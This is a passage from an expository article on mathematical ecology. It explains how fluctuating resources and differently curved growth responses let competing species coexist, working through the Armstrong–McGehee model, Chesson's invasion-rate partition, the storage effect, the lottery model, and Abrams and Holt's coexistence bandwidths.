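These proofs don't guarantee that real populations would last forever. Cole had objected in 1960 that every finite population eventually dies out by chance. Armstrong and McGehee accept this and say that differential equations can show only a strong tendency to coexist.

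### More species, and why densities cannot be fixed

In a 1975 doctoral thesis, Zicarelli extended the proof to show that any number of predator species can coexist stably on one prey species. The equations allow this for suitably chosen growth curves, but that does not imply that a typical prey species could support dozens of competing predators.

Living prey are not essential either if there are several resources. In *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, Armstrong and McGehee (1976) built a model in which any number of species coexist on four resources, such as nutrients or space, which become available again as soon as a consumer dies. Three of the species compete in a way that makes their numbers cycle, and each of the other species grows during its own part of the cycle. Armstrong and McGehee admit that some features of the model are biologically strained.

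In all these examples the densities fluctuate, and they have to. Earlier ecologists had argued that a steady state with more species than resources is infinitely unlikely. McGehee and Armstrong prove something stronger, that a stable steady state of this kind is impossible. The argument has three steps:

1. With fewer resources than species, an arbitrarily small change to the growth rates is enough to remove every steady state in which all the species are present. For two predators with equal requirements, a tiny increase in one death rate does it.
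2. If a steady state were stable, an attractor block shaped like a solid ball would surround it. The block would survive a small enough change to the equations.
3. A block of that shape must contain a steady state. The change in the first step would leave it without one, which is a contradiction.

A solid ring escapes the contradiction because the populations can circulate around it without ever coming to rest.

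Species can share one prey at fixed densities if something other than the prey also limits them. Ruan and colleagues simulated two predators with saturating feeding rates, and the stronger excluded the weaker. When they added deaths that increase with the stronger predator's own density, as fighting, cannibalism or disease might cause, all three populations settled at constant levels. This is consistent with the theorem because the stronger predator's density is then a second limiting factor.

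### Is the exclusion principle refuted?

The claim that n species can never coexist on fewer than n resources is false as a general rule. Armstrong and McGehee conclude that it holds in general only for coexistence at fixed densities. It also holds for fluctuating populations if growth is linear, or if there is a single resource that consumers release as soon as they die.

Hutchinson had defended the principle as logically true and therefore useful. If species coexist under conditions where the principle rules it out, one of its biological assumptions must be wrong, and ecologists can look for it. Armstrong and McGehee reply that linear growth is not a reasonable biological assumption. Experimenters can approximate a uniform, constant environment by growing bacteria in a well-mixed vessel, but every species has a maximum growth rate, however much food it has. They would therefore rather restrict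 the principle than defend the assumption of linear growth.

Researchers also disputed what counts as a single resource. In 1970 Levin proposed replacing resources with more abstract "limiting factors". Under this definition, the prey supply two factors, their density and their growth rate, and also count as a third species. Koch disagreed with Armstrong and McGehee about what the simulation implied for Levin's version of the principle. Armstrong and McGehee's argument seems sound, since three species still persist on two factors. Levin's proof assumed that growth is linear in the factors, so it fails for the same reason as the other proofs.

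### Viruses and grazers that share one microbe

A recent model of ocean plankton has much the same structure as the 1980 example. Single-celled grazers eat the photosynthetic bacterium *Prochlorococcus*, and viruses infect it and burst its cells. Frémont, Beckett and colleagues wanted to include viruses in large-scale ocean models, so they needed a model in which viruses and grazers can both persist (*Coexistence of Photosynthetic Marine Microorganisms, Viruses and Grazers*, 2026).

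In the simplest version of the model, an infected cell bursts immediately, and the virus and the grazer both grow in proportion to the number of cells. One always excludes the other. The grazer wins if viruses attach to cells slowly, and the virus wins if they attach quickly.

Frémont and colleagues then added a stage of infected cells that burst only after a delay, the latent period. The virus and grazer could now coexist in part of the range where the virus had previously excluded the grazer, but only with oscillating populations. The delay causes virus and host numbers to cycle. It also limits how fast the virus can multiply when cells are plentiful, because each infection takes time to produce new viruses. The virus therefore resembles species 1, with a saturating response and a tendency to cause cycles, and the grazer resembles species 2.

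The invasion growth rates fit this interpretation. When the grazer is resident, the bacteria settle at a steady density and the virus can invade without fluctuations. When the virus is resident, the grazer would decline if cell density stayed at its average, so it can invade only where the effect of relative nonlinearity outweighs this disadvantage.

The invasion test mostly agreed with the simulations. In 71% of the cases where both enemies were still present after 20 simulated years, all ten repeats of the test predicted coexistence, and in 85% at least one repeat did. In some of the remaining cases, the simulated populations were still drifting slowly towards exclusion. In others, the virus and its host could not persist without the grazer, so the grazer had no resident virus population to invade.

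Oscillations are probably not the main reason that viruses and grazers coexist in the sea. They allow coexistence only within a narrow range of latent periods and attachment rates. The viruses that attach fastest would need latent periods of up to about ten days, but the longest latent period in the measurements that Frémont and colleagues used is 1.75 days. If a virus attaches fast and has a short latent period, the oscillations become so large that the bacteria, the virus and the grazer all die out.

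Other additions to the model made coexistence easier. Losses that rise with a predator's own density considerably widened the range of conditions for coexistence, in line with Ruan and colleagues' result. A bacterial strain that resists infection gave the grazer food that the virus could not fully exploit, and in some cases all the populations then settled at constant densities. Frémont and colleagues recommend that ocean models with viruses include moderate to strong resistance.

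## The general definition, and how it differs from the storage effect

In the Armstrong–McGehee example, species 2 has a linear response and holds the prey steady, so we only need to know the mean prey density when species 1 is resident. Few real pairs are this simple. Both species may have curved responses, the resource may fluctuate whichever species is resident, and the weather may affect both species directly as well as through their food. Ecologists then need a way to tell how much of an invasion growth rate comes from curvature.

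*Multispecies competition in variable environments* (Chesson, 1994) provides a general method for splitting an invasion growth rate into a sum of terms, one of which is relative nonlinearity. The method applies to environments that vary over time. Chesson extended it to differences between places in *General theory of competitive coexistence in spatially-varying environments* (2000).

### The terms of an invasion growth rate

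The method sorts everything that affects a species' growth into two variables. The environmental parameter, E, covers influences that the populations cannot change, such as temperature or rainfall. The interaction parameter, C, covers influences that depend on population densities, such as the amount of food left or the number of predators. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Approximate growth as a function of E and C near a point where growth is zero, using the slopes and curvatures there (a second-order Taylor expansion).
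2. Average the result over time. Squared deviations become variances, and products of two deviations become covariances.
3. Do this for the invader and for each resident, under the conditions that the residents create.
4. Subtract the residents' average growth from the invader's, after scaling it to allow for differences in how sensitive the species are to competition.

The residents' average growth is zero, so the last step leaves the total unchanged. Its purpose is to turn each term into a comparison between invader and residents. Barabás and colleagues write the result as

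invasion growth rate ≈ r′ + Δρ + ΔN + ΔI + Δκ

| Term | Name | Source of the invader's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| r′ | Density-independent effects (ΔE in some papers) | Fixed differences in how well the species suit the environment |
| Δρ | Linear density-dependent effects | Dependence on different resources or predators, at their average levels |
| ΔN | Relative nonlinearity | Different curvature in the responses to a fluctuating resource or predator |
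| ΔI | Storage effect | Good conditions that coincide with weak competition |
| Δκ | Growth-density covariance | Individuals concentrated in the places where they grow best |

Two of the five drop out for species that share one resource in a well-mixed place. Δκ requires differences between places, and Δρ cancels in the scaling for the same reason that Volterra's bracket cancelled. Of the remaining three, r′ depends on fixed properties of the species and cannot be positive for both of them. Two such species can therefore coexist only through ΔN, ΔI or both.

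Authors differ on the sign of ΔN. Chesson usually treats C as the intensity of competition, which lowers growth, and subtracts ΔN in the partition, so a positive ΔN in his papers lowers the invader's growth rate. Barabás and colleagues changed the signs because C can also include helpful interactions and because they found that the extra minus signs often caused mistakes. The formulas below follow their convention, in which a positive ΔN raises the invader's growth rate.

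### The variance condition for two species

For two species on one resource, the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Let g′ and g″ be the slope and curvature (the first and second derivatives) of a species' growth curve at its own R*. Near that point,

g(R) ≈ g′(R − R*) + ½g″(R − R*)²

If the resource has mean R̄ and variance V, and R̄ stays close to R*, the average of the squared term is approximately V. Dividing the average growth rate by g′, and writing c for g″/g′, gives

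average growth rate / g′ ≈ R̄ − R* + ½cV

c measures how sharply the curve bends relative to its slope. It is negative for a saturating curve, zero for a straight line and positive for an accelerating curve. For the saturating response used so far, c = −2/(R* + H), so the relative bend is sharpest for a species with a low requirement and a low half-saturation constant.

A resident's average growth rate is zero, so it must keep the mean resource at R*_resident − ½c_resident V_resident. For a saturating resident this is above its R*, as Jensen's inequality requires. Putting this mean into the invader's equation gives

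invasion growth rate / g′_invader ≈ (R*_resident − R*_invader) + ½(c_invader − c_resident)V_resident

The first bracket is the result for a constant resource. The second part is ΔN, divided by the invader's slope. (The factor ½ disappears from the formula for ΔN that Barabás and colleagues print, although it is present in the expansion that leads to it.)

Let V₁ be the variance when species 1 is resident and V₂ the variance when species 2 is. Species 2 can invade if R*₂ − R*₁ is less than ½(c₂ − c₁)V₁. Species 1 can invade if the same gap is more than ½(c₂ − c₁)V₂. Mutual invasibility therefore requires

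½(c₂ − c₁)V₂ < R*₂ − R*₁ < ½(c₂ − c₁)V₁

Species 1 is defined as the more saturating species, so c₂ − c₁ is positive, and the condition can hold only if V₁ is greater than V₂. Levins described this in 1979 as "consuming the variance". The species that benefits from the variance must also reduce it when common, just as a species that benefits from a food must deplete it.

In the Armstrong–McGehee example, c₁ is −2/150, and c₂ and V₂ are zero. The condition becomes 0 < 11 < V₁/150, so species 2 can invade if the standard deviation of prey density is above about 41. The prey cycle between 25 and 240 has a standard deviation well above that.

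If the variance is the same whichever species is resident, the two limits coincide, leaving no range for coexistence. The fluctuations then only shift the balance towards species 2, by ½(c₂ − c₁)V in units of the resource. This shift is equalizing as long as species 1 remains ahead.

The lower limit means that if the resource still fluctuates when species 2 is resident, species 1 can return from low density only if its R* is lower than species 2's by at least ½(c₂ − c₁)V₂.

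The same formulas separate the stabilizing effect from the average fitness difference. The mean of the two scaled invasion growth rates is

stabilization = ¼(c₂ − c₁)(V₁ − V₂)

and the average fitness difference in favour of species 1 is

(R*₂ − R*₁) − ¼(c₂ − c₁)(V₁ + V₂)

The difference between the variances stabilizes coexistence, and their sum puts the species with the lower R* at a disadvantage. Changing V₁ alone changes both, which is one reason Barabás and colleagues object to treating them as independent.

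### How accurate the approximation is

The example with two resource levels can be used to check the approximation, because its exact answer is known. Species 1 has c₁ = −1 and R*₁ = 1, and species 2 has a linear response. Species 2 can invade if its R* is below the mean resource level, so the exact upper limit on the gap is R̄ − 1. The approximate limit is ½V₁.

| Resource alternates between | Variance | Approximate upper limit | Exact upper limit |
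|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.67 and 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.087 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 and 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 and 4 | 3.52 | 1.76 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 and 5 | 5.76 | 2.88 | 1.60 |

The approximation is good for small swings, 12.5% too high for swings between 0.5 and 2, and 80% too high for swings between 0.2 and 5. The error arises because the expansion replaces a curve that levels off with a parabola that turns down. At a resource level of 5, species 1 grows at 0.33 per day, but on the parabola it would shrink at 1 per day. The formula therefore exaggerates how much species 1 loses from wide swings and how much room this leaves for species 2.

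Large errors are a particular risk in invasion calculations. Barabás and colleagues point out that removing one species is a big disturbance, which may push the resource far from the level around which the expansion is accurate.

Johnson and Hastings distinguish "small-noise" terms, which come from the expansion, from "exact" terms, which use the full growth function and add up to the true invasion growth rate. They note that some of the best-known presentations, including Chesson (1994), mix the two in one equation. The small-noise terms are easier to interpret because each corresponds to a recognisable cause, such as a variance or a covariance, but they are less suitable for measuring coexistence when populations cycle widely. Researchers with a fitted model can instead calculate the exact terms by simulation.

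### The storage effect

Relative nonlinearity depends on how much the resource varies, while the storage effect depends on when the resource is plentiful. Two extreme cases separate the mechanisms completely.

In the Armstrong–McGehee model, nothing outside the populations changes, so E is constant. It therefore cannot covary with anything, and ΔI is zero. Any benefit either predator gets from the fluctuations comes from ΔN.

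For the opposite case, imagine two mirror-image species in a year with wet and dry seasons of equal length. Each species gains 0.15 per day per unit of resource in its favourite season and 0.05 in the other, and dies at a rate of 0.35 per day. At any moment, growth is linear in the resource, so ΔN is zero. When the wet-season specialist is resident, it eats the resource down to 3 in the wet season and leaves it at 5 in the dry season.

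| | Wet season, R = 3 | Dry season, R = 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-season specialist (resident) | 0.15 × 3 − 0.35 = +0.10 | 0.05 × 5 − 0.35 = −0.10 | 0 |
| Dry-season specialist (invader) | 0.05 × 3 − 0.35 = −0.20 | 0.15 × 5 − 0.35 = +0.40 | +0.10 |

The resident uses the resource most efficiently when it has made the resource scarce, so the covariance between its efficiency and the resource is −0.05. The invader is too rare to deplete the resource, and it is most efficient in the season when the resident leaves the most, so its covariance is +0.05. The invader's covariance minus the resident's is ΔI, which is 0.10 per day. If the dry-season specialist is the resident instead, the seasons are reversed and the wet-season specialist invades at the same rate.

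The resource has the same variance in both cases, so a difference in curvature could not have stabilized this pair. If the resource stayed at 3.5 all year, each species' average growth would be zero whichever was resident, so neither could recover from rarity.

Johnson and Hastings list three ingredients of the storage effect. The species must respond differently to the environment, the environment must covary with competition, and their effects must interact, so that the effect of a good season depends on the level of competition. In the example, the interaction arises because efficiency multiplies the amount of resource.

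The name "storage effect" is misleading, since nothing in this example is stored. The term comes from models in which long-lived adults or dormant seeds carry the gains of a good year through bad ones. *The storage effect is not about bet-hedging or population stage-structure* (2022) argues that these life stages are one way to produce the interaction but are not part of the definition. It compares the storage effect to a p-value, for which no explanation is short, correct and intuitive at once.

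The boundary between the terms also depends partly on how the modeller defines E and C. Barabás and colleagues give an extreme example in which C is the whole growth rate and E is zero. The covariance between E and C is then zero by definition, and other covariances in the expansion take its place. The invasion growth rate is the same, but a reader who looked only at the covariance between E and C would conclude that there was no storage effect.

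### Both mechanisms in the lottery model

Both mechanisms can operate in the same community. The standard model for studying them together is the lottery model, which Chesson and Warner introduced in 1981 for reef fish. Adults hold territories, and young fish can settle only when an adult dies. Each year a fraction δ of a species' adults die, and the young of all species compete for the vacant sites as in a lottery, each with an equal chance. Recruitment varies because the number of young per adult, B, changes from year to year.

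If C is the number of young per vacant site, then each species multiplies in a year by

1 − δ + B/C

Its growth rate is the logarithm of this number. In a year with no recruits, a species with δ = 0.7 loses 70% of its population and one with δ = 0.1 loses 10%. The longer-lived species loses less even after allowing for its slower pace of life, so variation in competition affects the two differently. Differences in lifespan alone are enough to make growth rates relatively nonlinear.

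The variance condition applies if the resource is the logarithm of vacant sites per young fish. At zero growth, the growth curve has slope δ and curvature δ(1 − δ), so c = 1 − δ. The shorter-lived species has the lower c and therefore corresponds to species 1, although neither curve saturates on this scale.

A species that occupies the whole reef faces competition only from its own young, so C varies exactly as much as its own recruitment does. Writing σ² for the variance of log B, the stabilization that comes from relative nonlinearity is

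¼(δ₁ − δ₂)(σ₁² − σ₂²)

This is large only if the species have very different death rates and the shorter-lived one has more variable recruitment. Yuan and Chesson (2015), in *The relative importance of relative nonlinearity and the storage effect*, found the same two conditions in a full analysis of the model.

The storage effect adds to this. Its stabilization, to the same approximation, is

½[(1 − δ₁)σ₁(σ₁ − ρσ₂) + (1 − δ₂)σ₂(σ₂ − ρσ₁)]

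where ρ is the correlation between the two species' recruitment, from −1 (one always does well when the other does badly) to +1 (their good and bad years coincide). The table uses an invented pair in which species 1 has δ = 0.7 and σ = 0.6, and species 2 has δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2. The values are growth rates per average adult lifetime.

| Correlation in recruitment | Stabilization from the storage effect | Stabilization from relative nonlinearity |
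|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.144 | 0.048 |
| 0 | 0.072 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.048 |

The storage effect is stronger than relative nonlinearity when the species have good years at different times. As their good years coincide more, the storage effect weakens and relative nonlinearity becomes the stronger mechanism. Yuan and Chesson likewise found that relative nonlinearity can compensate for a storage effect weakened by high correlation, and that it is sometimes the stronger mechanism or even the only one.

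In the last row, the perfect correlation removes the storage effect only because (1 − δ)σ happens to be 0.18 for both species. If δ₁ were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the storage effect would contribute 0.024 and relative nonlinearity would contribute 0.032.

Yuan and Chesson (2009), in *Coexistence by recruitment variation*, found that the storage effect was much stronger than relative nonlinearity in most cases, and that relative nonlinearity acted alone only in a narrow range of circumstances. They concluded that ecologists had mostly been justified in neglecting it. In 2015 they wrote that total neglect was not justified. The two results are compatible, since both papers trace the exceptions to differences in lifespan and in sensitivity to the environment. Neither paper settles how often short-lived species have more variable recruitment than long-lived ones, which cannot be determined from a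 model.

If all adults die every year (δ = 1), both mechanisms disappear from the model. The growth rate is then log B − log C, so every species responds to log C along the same straight line, and the effects of good conditions and competition add without interacting. But Johnson and Hastings (2022) report in *Coexistence in spatiotemporally fluctuating environments* that variation over time can promote a storage effect in the lottery model even without surviving adults, provided that conditions also differ between places.

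### How many species relative nonlinearity can support

At constant densities, the number of species that can coexist stably cannot exceed the number of limiting factors. Fluctuations add limiting factors. Barabás and colleagues illustrate this with two species that share one resource, R. One grows at b_A R − m_A, so its average growth depends only on the mean resource level. The other grows at b_B(R − R̄)² − m_B, so its average growth depends only on the variance. The two species are therefore limited by different factors, as they would be if one ate seeds and the other insects.

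Neither species is the better competitor in any absolute sense. Chesson designed his method to find out what fluctuations contribute, so it treats the mean as the baseline and the variance as the mechanism that lets the other species persist. Barabás and colleagues note that the calculation could, in principle, take the variance as the baseline instead.

Several resources provide more factors, because species can also differ in how they respond when two resources are scarce together. With L resources there are L means, L variances and L(L − 1)/2 covariances:

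| Resources | Means | Variances | Covariances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 45 | 65 |

To this order of approximation, each species' average growth rate is a weighted sum of these factors plus a constant. If the species coexist, all the averages must be zero, which gives one equation per species. If there are more equations than factors, they have no common solution except by coincidence. The number of factors is therefore an upper limit on the number of coexisting species, and relative nonlinearity contributes L(L + 1)/2 of the factors.

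Published counts vary. Johnson and Hastings give L(L − 1)/2 in a table, which includes the covariances but not the variances. That cannot be right for a single resource, because the formula then gives zero, meaning relative nonlinearity could support no species. Elsewhere in the same paper, they give L(L + 1) for variation in both space and time. This is twice L(L + 1)/2, which agrees with their finding that combining the two kinds of variation doubles the limit.

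The limit comes from the approximation, so it does not contradict Zicarelli's proof that any number of predators can coexist on one prey. If growth curves were parabolas, only the mean and variance of the resource would matter. With real curves, average growth also depends on how lopsided the fluctuations are, how often extremes occur, and so on, and each of these can act as a further limiting factor. Even two species that both have saturating growth curves respond to different averages of the fluctuating resource if their half-saturation constants differ.

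By a similar count, the storage effect can support L × M species if there are M distinct environmental states. Johnson and Hastings argue that it can support any number of species, as researchers often say, only if the supply of distinct environments is unlimited, and that an unlimited supply of distinct resources would have the same effect. They doubt that such limits matter much in nature, and admit that it is unclear how to build a realistic model in which relative nonlinearity reaches its own limit.

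### Disputes about how to interpret the term

Ecologists have generally treated relative nonlinearity as a minor mechanism. Chesson wrote in 2000 that it was "best viewed as modifying other mechanisms" because it had limited ability to maintain coexistence alone. For instance, it could reduce the advantage of a superior competitor whose growth curve is more concave. In terms of the variance condition, he expected V₁ and V₂ to be similar, so fluctuations would mostly equalize the species' average fitness.

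Johnson and Hastings think this view generalises too far from the lottery model and a similar model of annual plants. It overlooks cycles and a fluctuating supply, under which a gleaner can make V₁ the larger variance. They accept the older view only where random variation affects birth and death rates. They cite Taylor's law, the widespread observation that more abundant populations vary more, as evidence that a gleaner often steadies a living resource by keeping it scarce.

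Their exception is too broad. They state that relative nonlinearity cannot maintain coexistence when the variation is random, whether it is in the consumers' own rates or the resource's. Yuan and Chesson's result is a counterexample. The environment drives all the variation in the lottery model, yet V₁ exceeds V₂ whenever the shorter-lived species has the more variable recruitment, and relative nonlinearity can then be the only stabilizing mechanism. The variance condition is a safer guide than classifying variation by its source, because it directly compares how much variation occurs under each resident.

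The same condition can apply to predators as well as food, because two prey species that share a predator can have differently curved responses to changes in its numbers. Johnson and Hastings expect the mechanism to work in much the same way in this case, and cite models in which predator–prey cycles allow two prey species to coexist.

Relative nonlinearity also applies to variation between places. Differences in lifespan do not produce it across space, because a longer life does not help an individual that has settled in a poor place. According to Barabás and colleagues, differences in dispersal or in the time needed to handle prey can. Johnson and Hastings show, with a model of two consumers, that coexistence is possible if some places receive more of the resource than others. The effect is strongest if the consumers disperse widely, because dispersal carries many of them away from the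 rich places. Otherwise they build up there and eat the surplus, which reduces the contrast between rich and poor places.

The size of ΔN is also disputed. The usual scaling multiplies the resident's terms by the ratio of the two species' slopes, which is 0.4/0.25, or 1.6, in the example with two resource levels. When the resource alternates between 0.5 and 2, the approximate ΔN for species 2 is 0.11 per day with this scaling and 0.07 without it. The invasion growth rate is the same either way, because Δρ no longer cancels when the scaling is omitted, and it makes up the difference.

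Johnson and Hastings accept the scaling for some theoretical work, but warn that in studies of real communities, removing Δρ this way can greatly distort the other terms. They recommend either giving every resident equal weight or scaling by generation time, so that a fast-living species does not appear more important just because all its rates are higher. The choice of scaling cannot change which species invade, but values of ΔN from studies with different scalings are not directly comparable.

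## How large a competitive disadvantage the mechanism can offset

In the Armstrong–McGehee example, species 2 persists even though it needs 11% more prey than species 1. Ecologists long doubted that the mechanism could offset a much larger disadvantage. In *The Impact of Consumer–Resource Cycles on the Coexistence of Competing Consumers*, Abrams and Holt (2002) argue that the consensus that cycles between consumers and their resource promote coexistence only very weakly was premature. They cite work by Hsu, by Chesson, and by Anderies and Beisner as examples of that consensus.

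### Why the mechanism seemed weak

Coexistence requires R*₂ to lie between R*₁ and the mean resource level that species 1 maintains. Neither species' R* stays fixed in nature. The climate affects how much energy an animal needs, and predators or disease affect how many deaths its births must replace. If the interval is narrow, ordinary variation will soon push R*₂ outside it, and one species will exclude the other.

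Chesson expected fluctuations to be similar whichever species was resident, which would leave almost no range of competitive disadvantage over which the two species could coexist. Abrams and Holt knew of no empirical demonstration of the mechanism from the previous two decades.

Hsu (1980), in *A competition model for a seasonally fluctuating nutrient*, modelled a resource that arrives periodically from outside. The simulations indicated that two species could coexist on it, but this result does not bear directly on cycles that consumers cause.

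Abrams and Holt also suggest why ecologists might have overlooked the mechanism. Almost any two species differ somewhat in what they eat, so researchers tend to treat that difference as a sufficient explanation of their coexistence. But population cycles are not rare. One analysis they cite found them in roughly 30% of 694 long-term records of animal populations in the northern hemisphere.

### Coexistence bandwidth

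Abrams and Holt use the coexistence bandwidth, a term Armstrong introduced in 1976, to measure how much disadvantage the mechanism can offset. The bandwidth is the range of one species' resource requirement over which it can coexist with a given competitor. In the Armstrong–McGehee example, R*₂ can lie between 100 and about 140 and the carrying capacity K is 300, so the bandwidth is about 40/300, or 0.13 of K.

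Abrams and Holt put figures like 0.13 in context by comparing them with resource partitioning, in which competitors coexist because they eat different things. They use a model by the ecologist Robert MacArthur with two consumers and two equally productive resources, in which the consumers have linear responses and all densities settle to constant values. Each consumer prefers a different resource, and the overlap between their diets runs from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). For each bandwidth in the Armstrong–McGehee model, they calculate the overlap that would produce the same bandwidth in MacArthur's model when the competitor is equally efficient.

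The result depends mainly on b = K/H, the carrying capacity of the prey divided by the half-saturation constant of species 1. If b is 10, species 1 feeds at half its maximum rate when prey are at a tenth of their carrying capacity. The table gives bandwidths as fractions of K. Each figure in brackets is the largest ratio of R*₂ to R*₁ that allows coexistence, derived from the published bandwidths. The columns differ in the death rate of species 1, given as a percentage of the highest rate at which it still causes the prey population to cycle. Species 1 has its lowest death rate, and therefore its lowest resource requirement, in the rightmost column.

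| b | Death rate 80% | Death rate 50% | Death rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.004 (1.05) | 0.006 (1.1) | 0.003 (1.2) |
| 2.5 | 0.064 (1.3) | 0.077 (1.7) | 0.039 (2.0) |
| 5 | 0.232 (2.0) | 0.199 (3.0) | 0.100 (4.2) |
| 10 | 0.430 (3.3) | 0.317 (5.6) | 0.135 (7.9) |

The sceptics are right when b = 1.25, because the bandwidth is then equivalent to a diet overlap of 0.95 to 0.97, where each consumer takes its preferred resource only 7–10% faster than the other resource. With b = 10, the equivalent overlap is 0.25 to 0.52. At 0.25, each consumer takes its preferred resource seven times as fast as the other resource.

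When b is 10, lowering species 1's death rate narrows the bandwidth (the range of R*₂ in units of prey) but increases the relative disadvantage that species 2 can tolerate. At the widest bandwidth, 0.43 of K, species 2 can coexist with species 1 while needing up to 3.3 times as much prey. At a bandwidth of 0.135, it can need up to 7.9 times as much.

Comparison with the bandwidth in MacArthur's model slightly understates the disadvantage the mechanism can offset, because that bandwidth includes cases where species 2 is the better competitor. In the case with the widest range, R*₁ is 0.19 of K. Partitioning with the equivalent overlap would allow R*₂ to range from 0.07 to 0.50. With cycles, the range is 0.19 to 0.62, so species 2 is at a disadvantage throughout.

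It is uncertain how often b is large enough in nature. Abrams and Holt cite five studies that estimated it at 5 or more in natural or semi-natural conditions, including work on a predatory worm, lake trout and the predators of moose. But most measurements of half-saturation constants come from laboratories, and the constants may be very different in the wild.

### What narrows the range

The largest bandwidths come from cycles that are probably too extreme to be realistic. When b is high, prey density can fall many orders of magnitude below the carrying capacity, and a real population might not survive such low densities.

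Abrams and Holt therefore tried two changes that keep prey from becoming so rare: a steady trickle of immigrant prey, and a sigmoid response for species 1. In a sigmoid response, uptake accelerates at low prey densities before it levels off, so scarce prey are relatively safe. The table shows the highest values among the cases they calculated with b = 10. The ratios are again calculated from their figures.

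| Version of the model | Widest bandwidth | Largest R*₂/R*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 | 7.9 |
| Immigration at 1% of the prey's maximum growth | 0.33 | 4.2 |
| Immigration at 10% of the prey's maximum growth | 0.24 | 2.5 |
| Slightly sigmoid response | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Strongly sigmoid response | 0.13 | 1.6 |

Abrams and Holt conclude that, even with immigration, the mechanism can match a substantial degree of resource partitioning. But it loses most of its ability to offset very large disadvantages. These occur only when species 1 has a very low resource requirement (R*₁), and immigration suppresses the cycles most in that case. With immigration at 10%, coexistence is impossible when R*₁ is about 4% of K.

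Saturation in both consumers does even more damage. Abrams and Holt took a case with 1% immigration and b = 10 for species 1, and gave species 2 a saturating response with its own value, b₂:

| b₂ | Bandwidth |
|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.03 |

Species 2 now also loses from the fluctuations, by Jensen's inequality, so it needs a higher mean resource level to invade. This is the most serious limitation, because every real consumer has a maximum feeding rate. A nearly linear response is realistic only for a consumer that feeds far below its maximum rate at every resource level that occurs. The two responses still differ greatly when b₂ is 3, with species 2 taking prey 2.75 times as fast as species 1 at carrying capacity.

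The same pattern occurs without fluctuations. Barabás, Meszéna and Ostling (2011) explain in *Community robustness and limiting similarity in periodic environments* that the more alike two species are in what regulates their numbers, the smaller the range of external conditions in which both persist.

### What widens the range

An accelerating response in species 2 has the opposite effect, because species 2 gains from the fluctuations as well as from the higher mean. When Abrams and Holt modeled a response in which uptake rises with the square of prey density, the bandwidth was 40–50% of the range of requirements at which species 2 could survive alone, for many values of species 1's death rate.

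Behaviour can produce such a response. Suppose that the fitness an animal loses by foraging rises with the square of its foraging time. It then does best to forage for longer when food is plentiful. If food is twice as dense, the animal finds it twice as fast and searches for twice as long, so it eats four times as much.

The range also depends on how consumers turn food into offspring. It widens if extra food adds less and less to the growth of species 1, even when that species' feeding saturates only moderately. The three bandwidths for b = 10 rise from 0.43, 0.32 and 0.13 to 0.55, 0.52 and 0.17 if extra food adds more and more to the growth of species 2. How crowding limits the prey matters less. When Abrams and Holt concentrated the effects of crowding near the carrying capacity, mean prey density under species 1 rose from 0.40 to 0.52 of K.

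Real competitors usually differ somewhat in diet, so Abrams and Holt added a second resource. When the consumers had clearly different diets, cycles widened the range for coexistence only a little, because feeding on two resources at different rates made the cycles smaller or stopped them. When the diets were similar, cycles contributed more to coexistence than partitioning at almost every value of species 1's resource requirement that produced cycles. The mechanism is therefore most useful to species with few other ways to coexist.

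*Coexistence of cycling and dispersing consumer species* (Wilson and Abrams, 2005) extended the model to populations connected by dispersal. If local cycles are out of step, somewhere probably suits species 2 at any moment, which makes coexistence easier. But dispersal also reduces the local cycles, which makes coexistence harder. In the paper's simulations of individuals, less dispersal mostly restricted coexistence, whereas in its equations for linked populations, a low rate of dispersal often promoted it. The total numbers of consumers and prey may hardly vary even while local cycles maintain coexistence, so a survey of the whole area could miss the mechanism.

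### How wide the swings must be for a given gap

The earlier example with two resource levels can show how the necessary swings grow with the gap between the species. Let G be the ratio R*₂/R*₁, and let species 1 have the growth curve

g₁(R) = R/(R + R*₁) − ½

Suppose the resource spends equal time at a low level, R*₁/s, and a high level, sR*₁. Species 1 then grows at 1/(s + 1) − ½ at the low level and at s/(s + 1) − ½ at the high one. The two rates cancel, so species 1 averages zero for any s. The mean resource level is R*₁(s + 1/s)/2, so species 2, with its linear response, can invade if

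(s + 1/s)/2 > G

It breaks even at s = G + √(G² − 1). The high level is s² times the low one.

| G = R*₂/R*₁ | Low level, relative to R*₁ | High level, relative to R*₂ | Ratio of high to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 2.6 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 98 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.0 | about 400 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 2.0 | about 40,000 |

When the gap G is large, the necessary ratio of high to low resource levels is close to 4G², so a gap ten times as large requires a ratio a hundred times as large. The high level never has to exceed twice what species 2 needs, but the low level becomes extremely low because species 1 can grow at almost any resource level and must starve half the time for its growth to average zero. If rates are per day and each phase lasts 20 days, at G = 100 the resident shrinks about 20,000-fold in every lean phase. Many populations would die out by chance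 after such a decline.

This illustration uses invented growth curves and favours species 2, whose linear growth has no ceiling. When G is 10, giving species 2 a saturating response with a half-saturation constant of twice R*₂ raises the break-even ratio from about 400 to about 1,600. If the half-saturation constant is R*₂ or lower, no swing is wide enough, because species 2 would have to grow faster in the rich half of the time than its maximum feeding rate allows.

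In the Armstrong–McGehee model, where the cycles are self-generated, mean prey density cannot exceed the carrying capacity K, so G must also be less than K/R*₁. G can reach 100 only if species 1 can live on less than 1% of K. The largest value in Abrams and Holt's calculations is 7.9, in a case where R*₁ is 2% of K and the limit is therefore about 50.

### Externally imposed swings

Fluctuations can also come from seasons, weather or supply. Stewart and Levin (1973), in *Partitioning of resources and the outcome of interspecific competition*, compared continuous and seasonal resource supply. With a continuous supply, two species needed at least two resources to coexist. In the seasonal model, the species colonise a fresh batch of the resource and exhaust it, and a small fraction of the survivors then moves on to the next batch. Two species could coexist on a single resource in this model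 if one grew faster at high concentrations and the other at low ones.

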